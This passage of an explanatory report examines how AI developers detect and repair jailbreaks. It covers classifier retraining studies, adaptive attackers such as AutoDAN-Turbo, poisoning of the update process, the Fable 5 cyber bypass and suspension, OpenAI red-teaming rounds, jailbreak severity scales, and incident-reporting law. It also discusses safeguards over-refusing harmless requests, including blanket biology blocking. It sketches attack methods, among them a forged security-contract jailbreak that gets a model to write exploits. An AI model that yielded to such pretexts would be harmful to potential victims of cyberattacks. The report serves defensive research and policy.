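The second and third columns of scores are the most useful evidence on premise 4. Five fixes for other threats together raised the score for mathematical disguises by about 11 points, and a sixth, aimed at mathematical disguises, raised it by another 28. Fixes for other threats helped even less with territorial misinformation. In this product, fixes generalised well within a class of attack but only slightly to other classes.

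Within a class, the gains extended beyond the company's own examples to published attacks that Ming and colleagues had kept out of training. The classifier's score on a classical-Chinese attack rose from 74.8 to 94.0 with the first fix, and its score on an attack using mathematical logic rose from 77.3 to 92.4 with the sixth. AdaptiveGuard, which they ran for comparison, came close to the classifier's scores on several jailbreaks but scored 18.8 on territorial misinformation. Those prompts look like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard's detector never flagged them and it never started learning.

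The system failed to stop only one threat, an attack in a language with little training data. The models that generate the variants are weak in such languages, so their prompts were poor, and the company's staff took over after two failed rounds. The system also handles only single exchanges, so it doesn't cover attacks like Crescendo that build up over a conversation. The scores come from the vendor, on test sets drawn mainly from its own traffic, and most of the threats were far less technical than weapons development.

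### Attackers who respond to the fix

Tests with a fixed set of prompts can make a defence look much better than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91% of the public prompts correctly but only 34% of the new ones, which is worse than guessing. Its training data may have included the public prompts or very similar ones. Another guardrail's accuracy fell by only about six points, so a large drop is not inevitable.

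*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which query the defended model and refine their prompts based on its replies. Llama Guard 3 cut the attack success rate on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 25.6% to 8.2% against prompts prepared in advance, but it made almost no difference against AutoDAN-Turbo.

The paper's own defence learns from failures without retraining the model. After each task, a language model reviews what happened. If it finds harm, the system stores the case and writes a rule covering what to check for and how to respond. It then groups related rules under more general ones and adds the most relevant rules to the instructions for later tasks. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which each attacker eventually succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

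| Defence | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, never updated | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor, a fixed library of safety rules | 93.4% | 35.2% |
| Stored examples of past attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% |
| Rules written from those attacks | 28.1% | 14.0% |
| Rules grouped under general ones | 17.8% | 7.8% |

The last three rows show the effect of remembering an attack separately from the effect of generalising from it. Stored examples alone removed more than half of the successful attacks, and turning those examples into increasingly general rules removed more than half of the rest. This agrees with the result on generated variants, since both methods discard the details of a particular prompt and keep the strategy.

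An adaptive attacker still succeeded on about one request in six with AutoDAN-Turbo and one in thirteen with X-Teaming. These are reductions (*G*) of 82% and 84%, below the 93.6% that Peng and colleagues measured on prepared variants. On Kimi K3, which is harder to break even without the defence, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 19.4% to 10.4% and X-Teaming's from 28.1% to 10.5%, reductions of 46% and 63%. The reductions may be smaller partly because a model that fails less often gives the defence fewer failures to learn from. The comparison is slightly unfair to the updating defence, because it began each test with no rules and the attacker's early successes count against it.

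In one run of 100 harmful requests in the same study, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 against the undefended model, needing a median of three tries. With the updating defence it succeeded on 10, needing a median of 11.5. If each failed try had a 10% chance of being noticed, an attacker who succeeded on the third try would go unnoticed 81% of the time, and one who needed 11 or 12 tries only about a third of the time. So a fix that doesn't stop an attacker can still help the developer detect them, although this applies only to attackers who refine their prompts on the developer's own model. Someone who practises on a similar open-weight model gives the developer fewer failed tries to notice.

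Storing past jailbreaks helps a defence detect new ones from some attack methods more than others. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, started a defence with an empty library and let it add each jailbreak that its input check missed but its output check caught. After about 90 attacks, the input check detected 80% of jailbreaks, up from 3.3%. Detection quickly reached nearly 100% on attacks that reuse a template, because each new prompt closely resembled the stored ones. It was much lower on PAIR and the related method TAP, which use a language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly and so produce more varied text.

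That defence also depends on detecting its own failures. In a separate test of the finished system on confirmed jailbreaks, the input check missed 13.7%, and the output check caught only 15.9% of those misses. The system would have learned nothing from the other 84.1%. Piet and colleagues found that real jailbreaks changed slowly in 2023, which favours a defence that recognises attacks by their resemblance to earlier ones. But an attacker who knows that the defence works this way can deliberately use attacks that look different. Le and colleagues concede that their rules may not cover attacks that differ substantially from earlier failures.

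### What repeated fixes cost

Each fix can block some harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did. One fix may block too few to notice, but if each fix blocks a different 0.02% of harmless requests, 50 fixes block 1%.

The later studies found different rates of false alarms. Chang and colleagues' system wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, which caught far fewer attacks. Le and colleagues gave a model 14 rules learned from harmful tasks and then tested it on harmless ones. It refused 5.1% of them, having refused none without the rules. When the system kept learning during the harmless tasks, performance fell a little further. Some legitimate tasks included a step that looks suspicious by itself, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The reviewing model classified these tasks as harmful, and the system wrote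 rules that then blocked similar ones.

A developer can instead keep the refusal rate constant by raising the threshold for blocking, which is roughly what Peng and colleagues did. As the classifier has to detect more kinds of attack, it must then become more accurate overall or let more attacks through.

Fixes can also reduce refusals of harmless prompts. Before Sangfor's fix for role-play jailbreaks, its classifier caught 97% of the harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. After the fix, it caught as many of the harmful prompts and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones. The training data had paired harmful and harmless prompts in the same style, and the balance between them mattered. When Ming and colleagues trained the gambling fix with the proportions reversed, it blocked 8% of harmless prompts instead of 1.5%.

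Blocking a new jailbreak can also undo protection against older ones. A neural network trained only on new examples can lose what it learned from earlier ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Sangfor avoids this by retraining from the same starting model each time on the examples kept from every earlier round, and the last column of its table shows that the old protections held. With this method, the training set grows with each fix.

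However, its release rule allows some decline. The company accepts a new version if no earlier threat's score has dropped by more than five points compared with the version in use. Because that baseline changes with each release, a protection could lose four points in each of three rounds and pass every time. Comparing each new version with the best score achieved would prevent this. It would also make the check of the fix, the last stage of the exposure window, take longer as the list of old attacks grows.

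*Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that attackers can corrupt the update process so that a fix makes the classifier block harmless requests or let harmful ones through. Ming and colleagues keep a person at the start of every round partly to guard against this. This step takes about two hours of staff time per threat.

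## What the public record shows about real response times

The four-day exposure window in the earlier examples was invented, and real figures are hard to find. To measure a real window, an outsider would need to know when someone first used a jailbreak, when the developer heard about it, when a fix took effect and when someone checked it. Developers rarely publish all four dates. Some are missing even for the best-documented case, the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

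### Fable 5 from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic planned to use monitoring to detect and stop successful attacks quickly, and it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate.

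Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic but gives no date. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) says it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic.

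On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' findings to White House officials during a call about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

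Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had on Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and did not explain the threat. The export-control order, which barred foreign nationals from using either model, arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

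Senior Anthropic engineers flew to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer, and Anthropic promised only to restore their access as quickly as possible.

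### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic said from the start that the bypass was minor. On 12 June, it wrote that in the demonstration it had reviewed, Fable 5 identified a few simple vulnerabilities that were already publicly known and that other models could find without any bypass. Anthropic later tested whether eight other models could write the one exploit that Fable 5 had produced, and all of them succeeded, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that Amazon's researchers had reached only the safety margin of probably harmless requests.

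The administration objected to how Anthropic had handled the report. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials also said that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, but they published no evidence.

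Amazon has not publicly supported either Anthropic's view of the bypass or the government's. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

Many outside security experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and used to work on security at Microsoft, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software need to ask. About 100 security professionals, including some at Anthropic's competitor Google, signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the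 controls. They argued that several other models, some of them Chinese, could review code for flaws in a similar way.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little uplift. But it doesn't fully answer the government's complaint, which concerned what a developer should do before anyone knows how serious a bypass is. Leaving the model running during an investigation gives attackers extra days to use the bypass if it turns out to be serious, but withdrawing the model after every report cuts off everyone who relies on it, mostly over bypasses that turn out to be harmless. Anthropic argued that if the whole industry had to recall models over narrow jailbreaks, new releases would essentially halt.

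A 90-minute deadline also left no time for a proper repair, since even Sangfor's largely automatic retraining takes most of a day. Within 90 minutes, Anthropic could have withdrawn the model or blocked a much wider range of requests, but it could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier. The two sides also had no agreed scale for judging the bypass, although the Frontier Model Forum has since released a first version of one, according to Kumari in *Explained*.

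### What the 19 days can and cannot measure

The time Fable 5 spent offline includes the negotiations, so it can't be used to work out how long the engineering took. Anthropic says it spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's evidence with the government and other partners, and that it trained the new classifier in close cooperation with the government. It does not say when the classifier was ready. The repair took at most 22 days, the time between the launch on 9 June and the return on 1 July, but it may have taken much less.

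The order of the models' return also suggests that the classifier was not the only obstacle to restoring access. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet some of its users regained access four days before the government lifted the controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes these users as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so the government apparently considered who was using a model as well as what it would refuse.

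The government and Anthropic had been in conflict for months, first over military use of Claude and later over which foreign organisations could use Mythos models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. The same bypass at a different company might have led to a much shorter suspension, or none.

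The shutdown is easier to time. Anthropic switched off both models less than five hours after the order arrived. Clymer and colleagues rely on restricting access as the last resort, and the Fable 5 case confirms that a provider can do this for a hosted model on the same day. But Anthropic acted under a legal order, after reportedly refusing to do so voluntarily. A developer that plans to rely on withdrawal therefore has to consider whether its managers would choose to disconnect, in Anthropic's words, "hundreds of millions of people", and on what evidence.

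The shutdown came less than four days after launch, but that would have been long enough for an attacker to collect answers if the bypass had given serious help. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. According to Nolan, Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company. If the suspicion was correct, attackers were using the bypass before Anthropic intervened, and the public record contains no start date.

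Outside researchers revealed the bypass, and Anthropic doesn't claim in either of its statements that its own monitoring had already found it. This isn't strong evidence against the monitoring, because the researchers' requests resembled ordinary defensive work, which a system designed to detect serious attacks might reasonably ignore. But the case also can't support premise 2, that the developer notices successful misuse, because Anthropic learned of this bypass from a business partner with good reason to report it.

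### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic's figure of more than 99% applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic published no success rates for variants of that technique, before or after the fix, so outsiders can't calculate how well the fix generalises. The classifier might also stop similar requests, or people might already have found a new wording that gets past it.

Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that evaluates AI models, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The old safeguards had let the bypass through, so the same praise for both versions doesn't show how much the repair improved them.

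During the talks, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. They settled for a new classifier that still lets the known technique through in a small fraction of cases, together with Anthropic's promise to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

Kahn reports that Moussouris had written that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model less useful for defence. Her first claim seems too strong if the 99% figure is right, but the second has more support because the new classifier did flag more harmless requests. In a later article, she argued that blocking a model from finding bugs leaves them in place for attackers, who can find them with other tools.

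Anthropic later moved some way towards her position. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it said that its cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests than before, partly because users could now ask the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Anthropic had introduced a classifier against this behaviour within three weeks, and about two months later decided that much of it was acceptable.

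Anthropic also changed its 30-day data retention. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the company finishes developing a system that stores data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. For those customers, Anthropic has given up, at least temporarily, the stored data that its June statement described as a means of researching and fixing jailbreaks.

### A slower change to the biology safeguards

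Anthropic announced an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards on 7 August 2026. This update may have taken longer than the cybersecurity fix, but it was not a response to a jailbreak. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology requests blocked because Anthropic's tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. A person who asked it to explain a laboratory result could get an answer from a weaker model instead.

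Anthropic spent several weeks on the change. Its staff rewrote the rules on permitted and forbidden topics, asked a range of experts for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve either research or weapons development. A developer rushing to stop a jailbreak could skip much of this work but would risk blocking many honest users, as happened with the cybersecurity fix.

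Because Anthropic started with a very broad classifier, its slow progress toward a more precise one mostly hurt honest users. Biologists had a less capable model while the staff worked, but the delay gave attackers no new way in. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months. Fast repair is still necessary, though, because someone could find a jailbreak that gets past even a broad classifier.

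### Security flaws and jailbreaks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more details about its repairs than most developers, and its fastest repairs concern ordinary security flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two flaws in ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI, which had received early access to the product, found them after release. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

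CAISI's staff at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but then found that combining the flaws with another kind of attack worked about half the time. They reported the combined attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI tested the fix.

Two security companies describe similar repairs by OpenAI. Aurascape reported a weakness in ChatGPT agent's temporary virtual machines on 4 August 2025, and OpenAI confirmed it that day and patched it within two weeks. In June 2026, Zenity reported a flaw that let an attacker run a hidden agent with access to services the victim had already connected. OpenAI accepted the finding within a day and fixed the flaw four days after the report, according to SecurityWeek.

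These times are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about jailbreaks. Users were the victims of the flaws that CAISI and Zenity found, and wanted them fixed. Aurascape's case is closer to misuse because the weakness could have let users bypass safeguards. However, it was in the software around the model, which engineers can often correct directly.

From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August, the UK AI Security Institute used jailbreaks to attack OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to some by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further.

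OpenAI does not give a repair time for any single report, but it says the institute judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, the repairs had made universal jailbreaks harder to find and easier to detect, since developing one required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the test, so the institute could continue where an ordinary user would probably have been banned.

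The Decoder reported that the institute was later unable to verify OpenAI's final fix for the universal jailbreak it had found in GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let the institute see its safety monitor's reasoning and how its classifiers labelled each attempt. Some of the universal jailbreaks the institute found worked for long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Real attackers would not have had the information OpenAI provided and would probably have taken longer to find these jailbreaks, but they are not limited to a few rounds of testing.

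OpenAI measured the effect of one repair by testing GPT-5.6 before and after it, as part of the company's own search for jailbreaks. It used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

| Test of OpenAI's best automatically found jailbreak | Tasks the model solved |
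|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, before further fixes | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, after further fixes | 0% |

The first two rows are nearly equal, so this jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, unlike the disguised requests that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Opus 4. The safeguards already stopped most of the tasks before the repair and all of them afterwards. But the 0% applies to a single jailbreak, and OpenAI does not say how long the repair took.

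Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6, starting on 3 June 2026. OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. It published its safety report on 9 July, so each fix can have taken at most 36 days.

### The dated cases side by side

The table lists these cases and two others with no public repair date. One is the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI. The other involves Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Aliyeva reports in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* that the British security company Mindgard found jailbreaks for two Kimi models in July 2026, emailed Moonshot on 27 July and wrote again about a week later. Moonshot then began an internal review. Blank cells in the table mean the information is unknown.

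| Case | Found by | Discovery to report | Report to fix | Independent test of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, two security flaws, 2025 | CAISI | Immediate | Within one business day | |
| ChatGPT agent, virtual machine flaw, August 2025 | Aurascape | | Within two weeks | |
| OpenAI agent, security flaw, June 2026 | Zenity | | Four days | |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, biology jailbreaks, May to August 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | | | Yes, in repeated rounds |
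| xAI, universal jailbreak, October 2025 | Barton-Cooper | | | |
| GPT-5.5, universal cyber jailbreak, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | | | Institute could not verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6, universal cyber jailbreaks, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | | Before launch | Repeated rounds, with new jailbreaks in each |
| GPT-5.6, findings of private testers, June to July 2026 | Four organisations | | At most 36 days, before launch | |
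| Fable 5, cyber bypass, June 2026 | Amazon | | At most 22 days | Yes, by CAISI, according to Anthropic |
| Kimi models, jailbreaks, July 2026 | Mindgard | Less than four weeks | | |

The three exact repair times are all for security flaws. None of the jailbreaks has an exact time from report to fix, and the limits of 22 and 36 days are based on launch dates, not repair records. A developer that says it can fix a jailbreak within a day may be right, since Sangfor's retraining takes about a day, but these cases do not confirm it for a leading general-purpose model.

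The table also omits the start of the exposure window because nobody knows when any of these weaknesses was first used. When OpenAI fixed jailbreaks before launching GPT-5.6, attackers had no public product to use. Those fixes are evidence that the company can repair safeguards, but they can't show how much harm would occur before a released model was repaired.

### Why the published cases are not typical

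People with something to gain chose to publish most of these cases. OpenAI reported its one-day repair in an article about the success of its work with the two governments. Aurascape announced its finding in a press release in which its head of marketing applauded OpenAI's rapid response. A company that took three months to repair a jailbreak would have little reason to announce the delay, and good reason to keep quiet while the jailbreak still worked.

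The table also includes only cases that a researcher or partner chose to report, so the response times start when the report arrived. When attackers find a jailbreak, they may use it for months before the developer notices. Suppose researchers find ten jailbreaks and report them at once, attackers find another ten and use them for 60 days before the developer notices, and each repair takes two days. If the developer publishes only the reported cases, its average response time is two days, but the average exposure window across all 20 is 32 days.

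Slow or disputed cases can also attract more attention than routine ones. The Fable 5 suspension became news around the world because a government intervened, and the press reported the Kimi jailbreaks before anyone had announced a fix. Developers may have fixed hundreds of ordinary jailbreaks within hours without mentioning them. The published cases could therefore make response times look slower than they usually are, although for dangerous misuse, the lack of cases found by attackers probably distorts the public record more.

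OpenAI accounts for seven of the ten rows, which reflects how much it and its testers have published more than how often people break its models. Comparing developers using this table would penalise those that disclose the most. Google and Meta do not appear in the table.

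## The response times that companies, industry bodies and laws now require

Companies, industry bodies and legislators have written rules for what happens after a safeguard fails. Most of the deadlines in those rules are for reporting harm to a government. The main laws in Europe, California and New York don't say how many days a developer has to repair the safeguard.

### How Anthropic's draft scale produces a grade

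Anthropic proposes to use its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale to decide how to respond to each new jailbreak. The version it published in July 2026 has five grades: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each grade is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. The scale doesn't cover jailbreaks that help with chemical or biological weapons.

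An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong and an expert has to pick out the good ones.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little work it takes to get from the technique to a running attack. It concerns skill at prompting language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking.
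- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

The assessor then adds up the scores. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit", and adding makes sense if the danger is roughly the product of four quantities, *g* for gain, *b* for breadth, *w* for ease of weaponisation and *d* for discoverability:

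log(*gbwd*) = log *g* + log *b* + log *w* + log *d*.

On a logarithmic scale, a score of zero is equivalent to multiplying by one, so it doesn't cancel the other scores. A jailbreak that gave attackers no new capability could still score points for being broad, easy and public. Anthropic avoids this by grading any jailbreak with zero capability gain CJS-0, without scoring it further.

Capability gain depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the gain would have been large. Today the gain would be zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects it.

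The sum sets a minimum grade, which the assessor may raise. They might do so because the jailbreak has produced a single very dangerous result, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in common software, because it becomes more dangerous when combined with another unrepaired jailbreak, or because no repair will be available soon. In the last case, a higher grade can't make the engineers' work easier, so the developer would have to restrict access.

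The draft also lists what Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block, which helps an assessor judge what a jailbreak has unlocked. No one may use the model to write ransomware. Anthropic also blocks exploit development and penetration testing, at least until it can better identify legitimate professionals. If other models can also find a vulnerability, Anthropic considers finding it low-risk, but the classifiers still block many such requests as a safety margin.

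### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether the company helped write the framework.

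The Forum keeps the four axes under slightly different names and scores each from 0 to 3, while Anthropic's capability score goes up to 4. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and discovery under likelihood. Severity and likelihood together give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain also limits how far the other scores can move the rating in either direction, so a jailbreak that offers attackers little should not get a high rating just because it is well known.

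A jailbreak that scores zero on the Forum's scale still needs a response, but ordinary measures, such as enforcing the platform's usage policy, should be enough.

The two versions also appear to treat secrecy differently. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even if other people could easily find it. Under the Forum's version, as Tom's Hardware describes it, a jailbreak scores zero if finding it requires a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure. The Forum's test is safer because one researcher's silence doesn't stop an attacker from discovering the same technique.

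The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### One jailbreak, scored twice

Suppose a security consultant gives a coding model a forged contract for an authorised security test. The model then writes working attacks on web applications. These attacks are better than public tools can produce, but not as good as the model could write without safeguards. The consultant has tried the trick only on web applications and has to correct the model at every step. She found the trick in two weeks with an ordinary account and has told only the developer.

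Two weeks later, somebody else posts the same forged contract on a message board, along with a program that makes the corrections automatically. Users there discover that the contract also gets the model to write malware. The table scores the jailbreak on the Forum's scale at both times. Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of the scale, and scores of 1 and 2 are estimates between them.

| Axis | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | First report | Two weeks later |
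|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Similar to the model without safeguards | 2 | 2 |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 1 | 3 |
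| Total | | | 4 | 11 |

The total rises from 4 to 11 out of 12, although the final rating might rise less steeply because capability gain limits it. The scores for deployment and discovery rise because of what other people did after the first report. The score for scope was too low from the start, because the forged contract would always have worked for malware but nobody had tried it.

### How fast a high grade requires a response

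Anthropic's draft sets no deadline in hours or days for any grade. Anthropic comes closest to one in its June statement on redeploying Fable 5, where it promises that for the most severe jailbreaks it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks.

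This promise covers a small part of the exposure window. It takes effect only after Anthropic has detected the jailbreak and confirmed its severity, and it covers a preliminary measure rather than a tested fix. If the consultant's report had a total of 4, the promise would not set a deadline for Anthropic to act.

The Forum's scale also ranks jailbreaks. Kumari says it is meant to help organisations identify the most serious weaknesses and decide which to fix first. A developer could follow that order and still take months to fix each one.

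### What the developers' own policies promise

When Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy required "rapid remediation". The company had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to keep the whole system from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. This requirement makes premise 3 of the argument for rapid response a company rule. It sets no deadline in hours, so the time allowed depends on how quickly an attacker could do harm.

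In June 2026, Anthropic announced round-the-clock monitoring of its reporting channels. This shortens the wait for reports that arrive at night or on weekends, but it does nothing about jailbreaks that nobody reports. Anthropic also promises to "quickly" investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the US government and let it test the new safeguards. Those tests could provide an independent check, which most published fixes lack.

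In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI similarly expects monitoring to stop malicious users before they cause an unacceptable amount of harm, within an acceptable time that the framework doesn't define. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework provides for updating a model's safety case after release in response to red-teaming and new threat models. Safeguards may also change, but the framework sets no deadline for changing them.

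The policies are more precise about when a model needs safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks set capability thresholds, and a developer whose model crosses one must add safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. The thresholds can delay a release, but they don't limit how long a developer may leave a broken safeguard in use.

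This freedom also affects people who report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even when a report comes from FAR.AI, which has many industry contacts, developers dispute the severity of the findings, decide on their own when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

### Reporting an incident and repairing a safeguard

Policymakers sometimes use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably, which the Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns can produce ineffective rules. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides for a May 2026 workshop, describes an incident report as a formal notice to a government body. Of the three, only incident response includes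 repairing the failed safeguard.

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the things covered. A company that learns of a jailbreak that works on several models can warn the others, and their exposure windows may end sooner. But outsiders can't tell how often this happens. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the details of how members implement and use the agreement are unclear. It also reports finding no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI.

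The law is much more specific about reports. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
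| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

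Under the EU Code, the reporting time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. If someone uses a jailbreak in January to plan an attack and carries it out in June, the developer may have nothing to report until June, five months after its safeguard was broken. The Code requires an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A sample company framework on METR's website, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), also sets reporting times by the severity of the incident.

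A jailbreak by itself would usually not trigger these duties. SB 53 counts harm from a "catastrophic risk" as a critical safety incident, and defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The other categories are injuries caused by stolen weights or by a model that has escaped human control, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. For example, if a researcher gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent and then emails the company about it, that doesn't fall into any of these categories.

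None of the three rules sets a deadline for repairing a safeguard. The EU Code comes closest, because it requires a developer to keep the risk from its model at an acceptable level and, if necessary, to restrict or withdraw the model. A serious jailbreak could raise the risk above that level, which would oblige the developer to act.

SB 53 could make a deadline binding if a developer set one. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they will respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. A company that wrote "we repair critical jailbreaks within 48 hours" into its framework would risk a fine whenever it took longer, while a company that promised only to act "promptly" would be much harder to penalise. The law therefore gives developers a reason to avoid specific deadlines, although most of the vague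 wording in their policies is older than the law.

### Effort that follows danger

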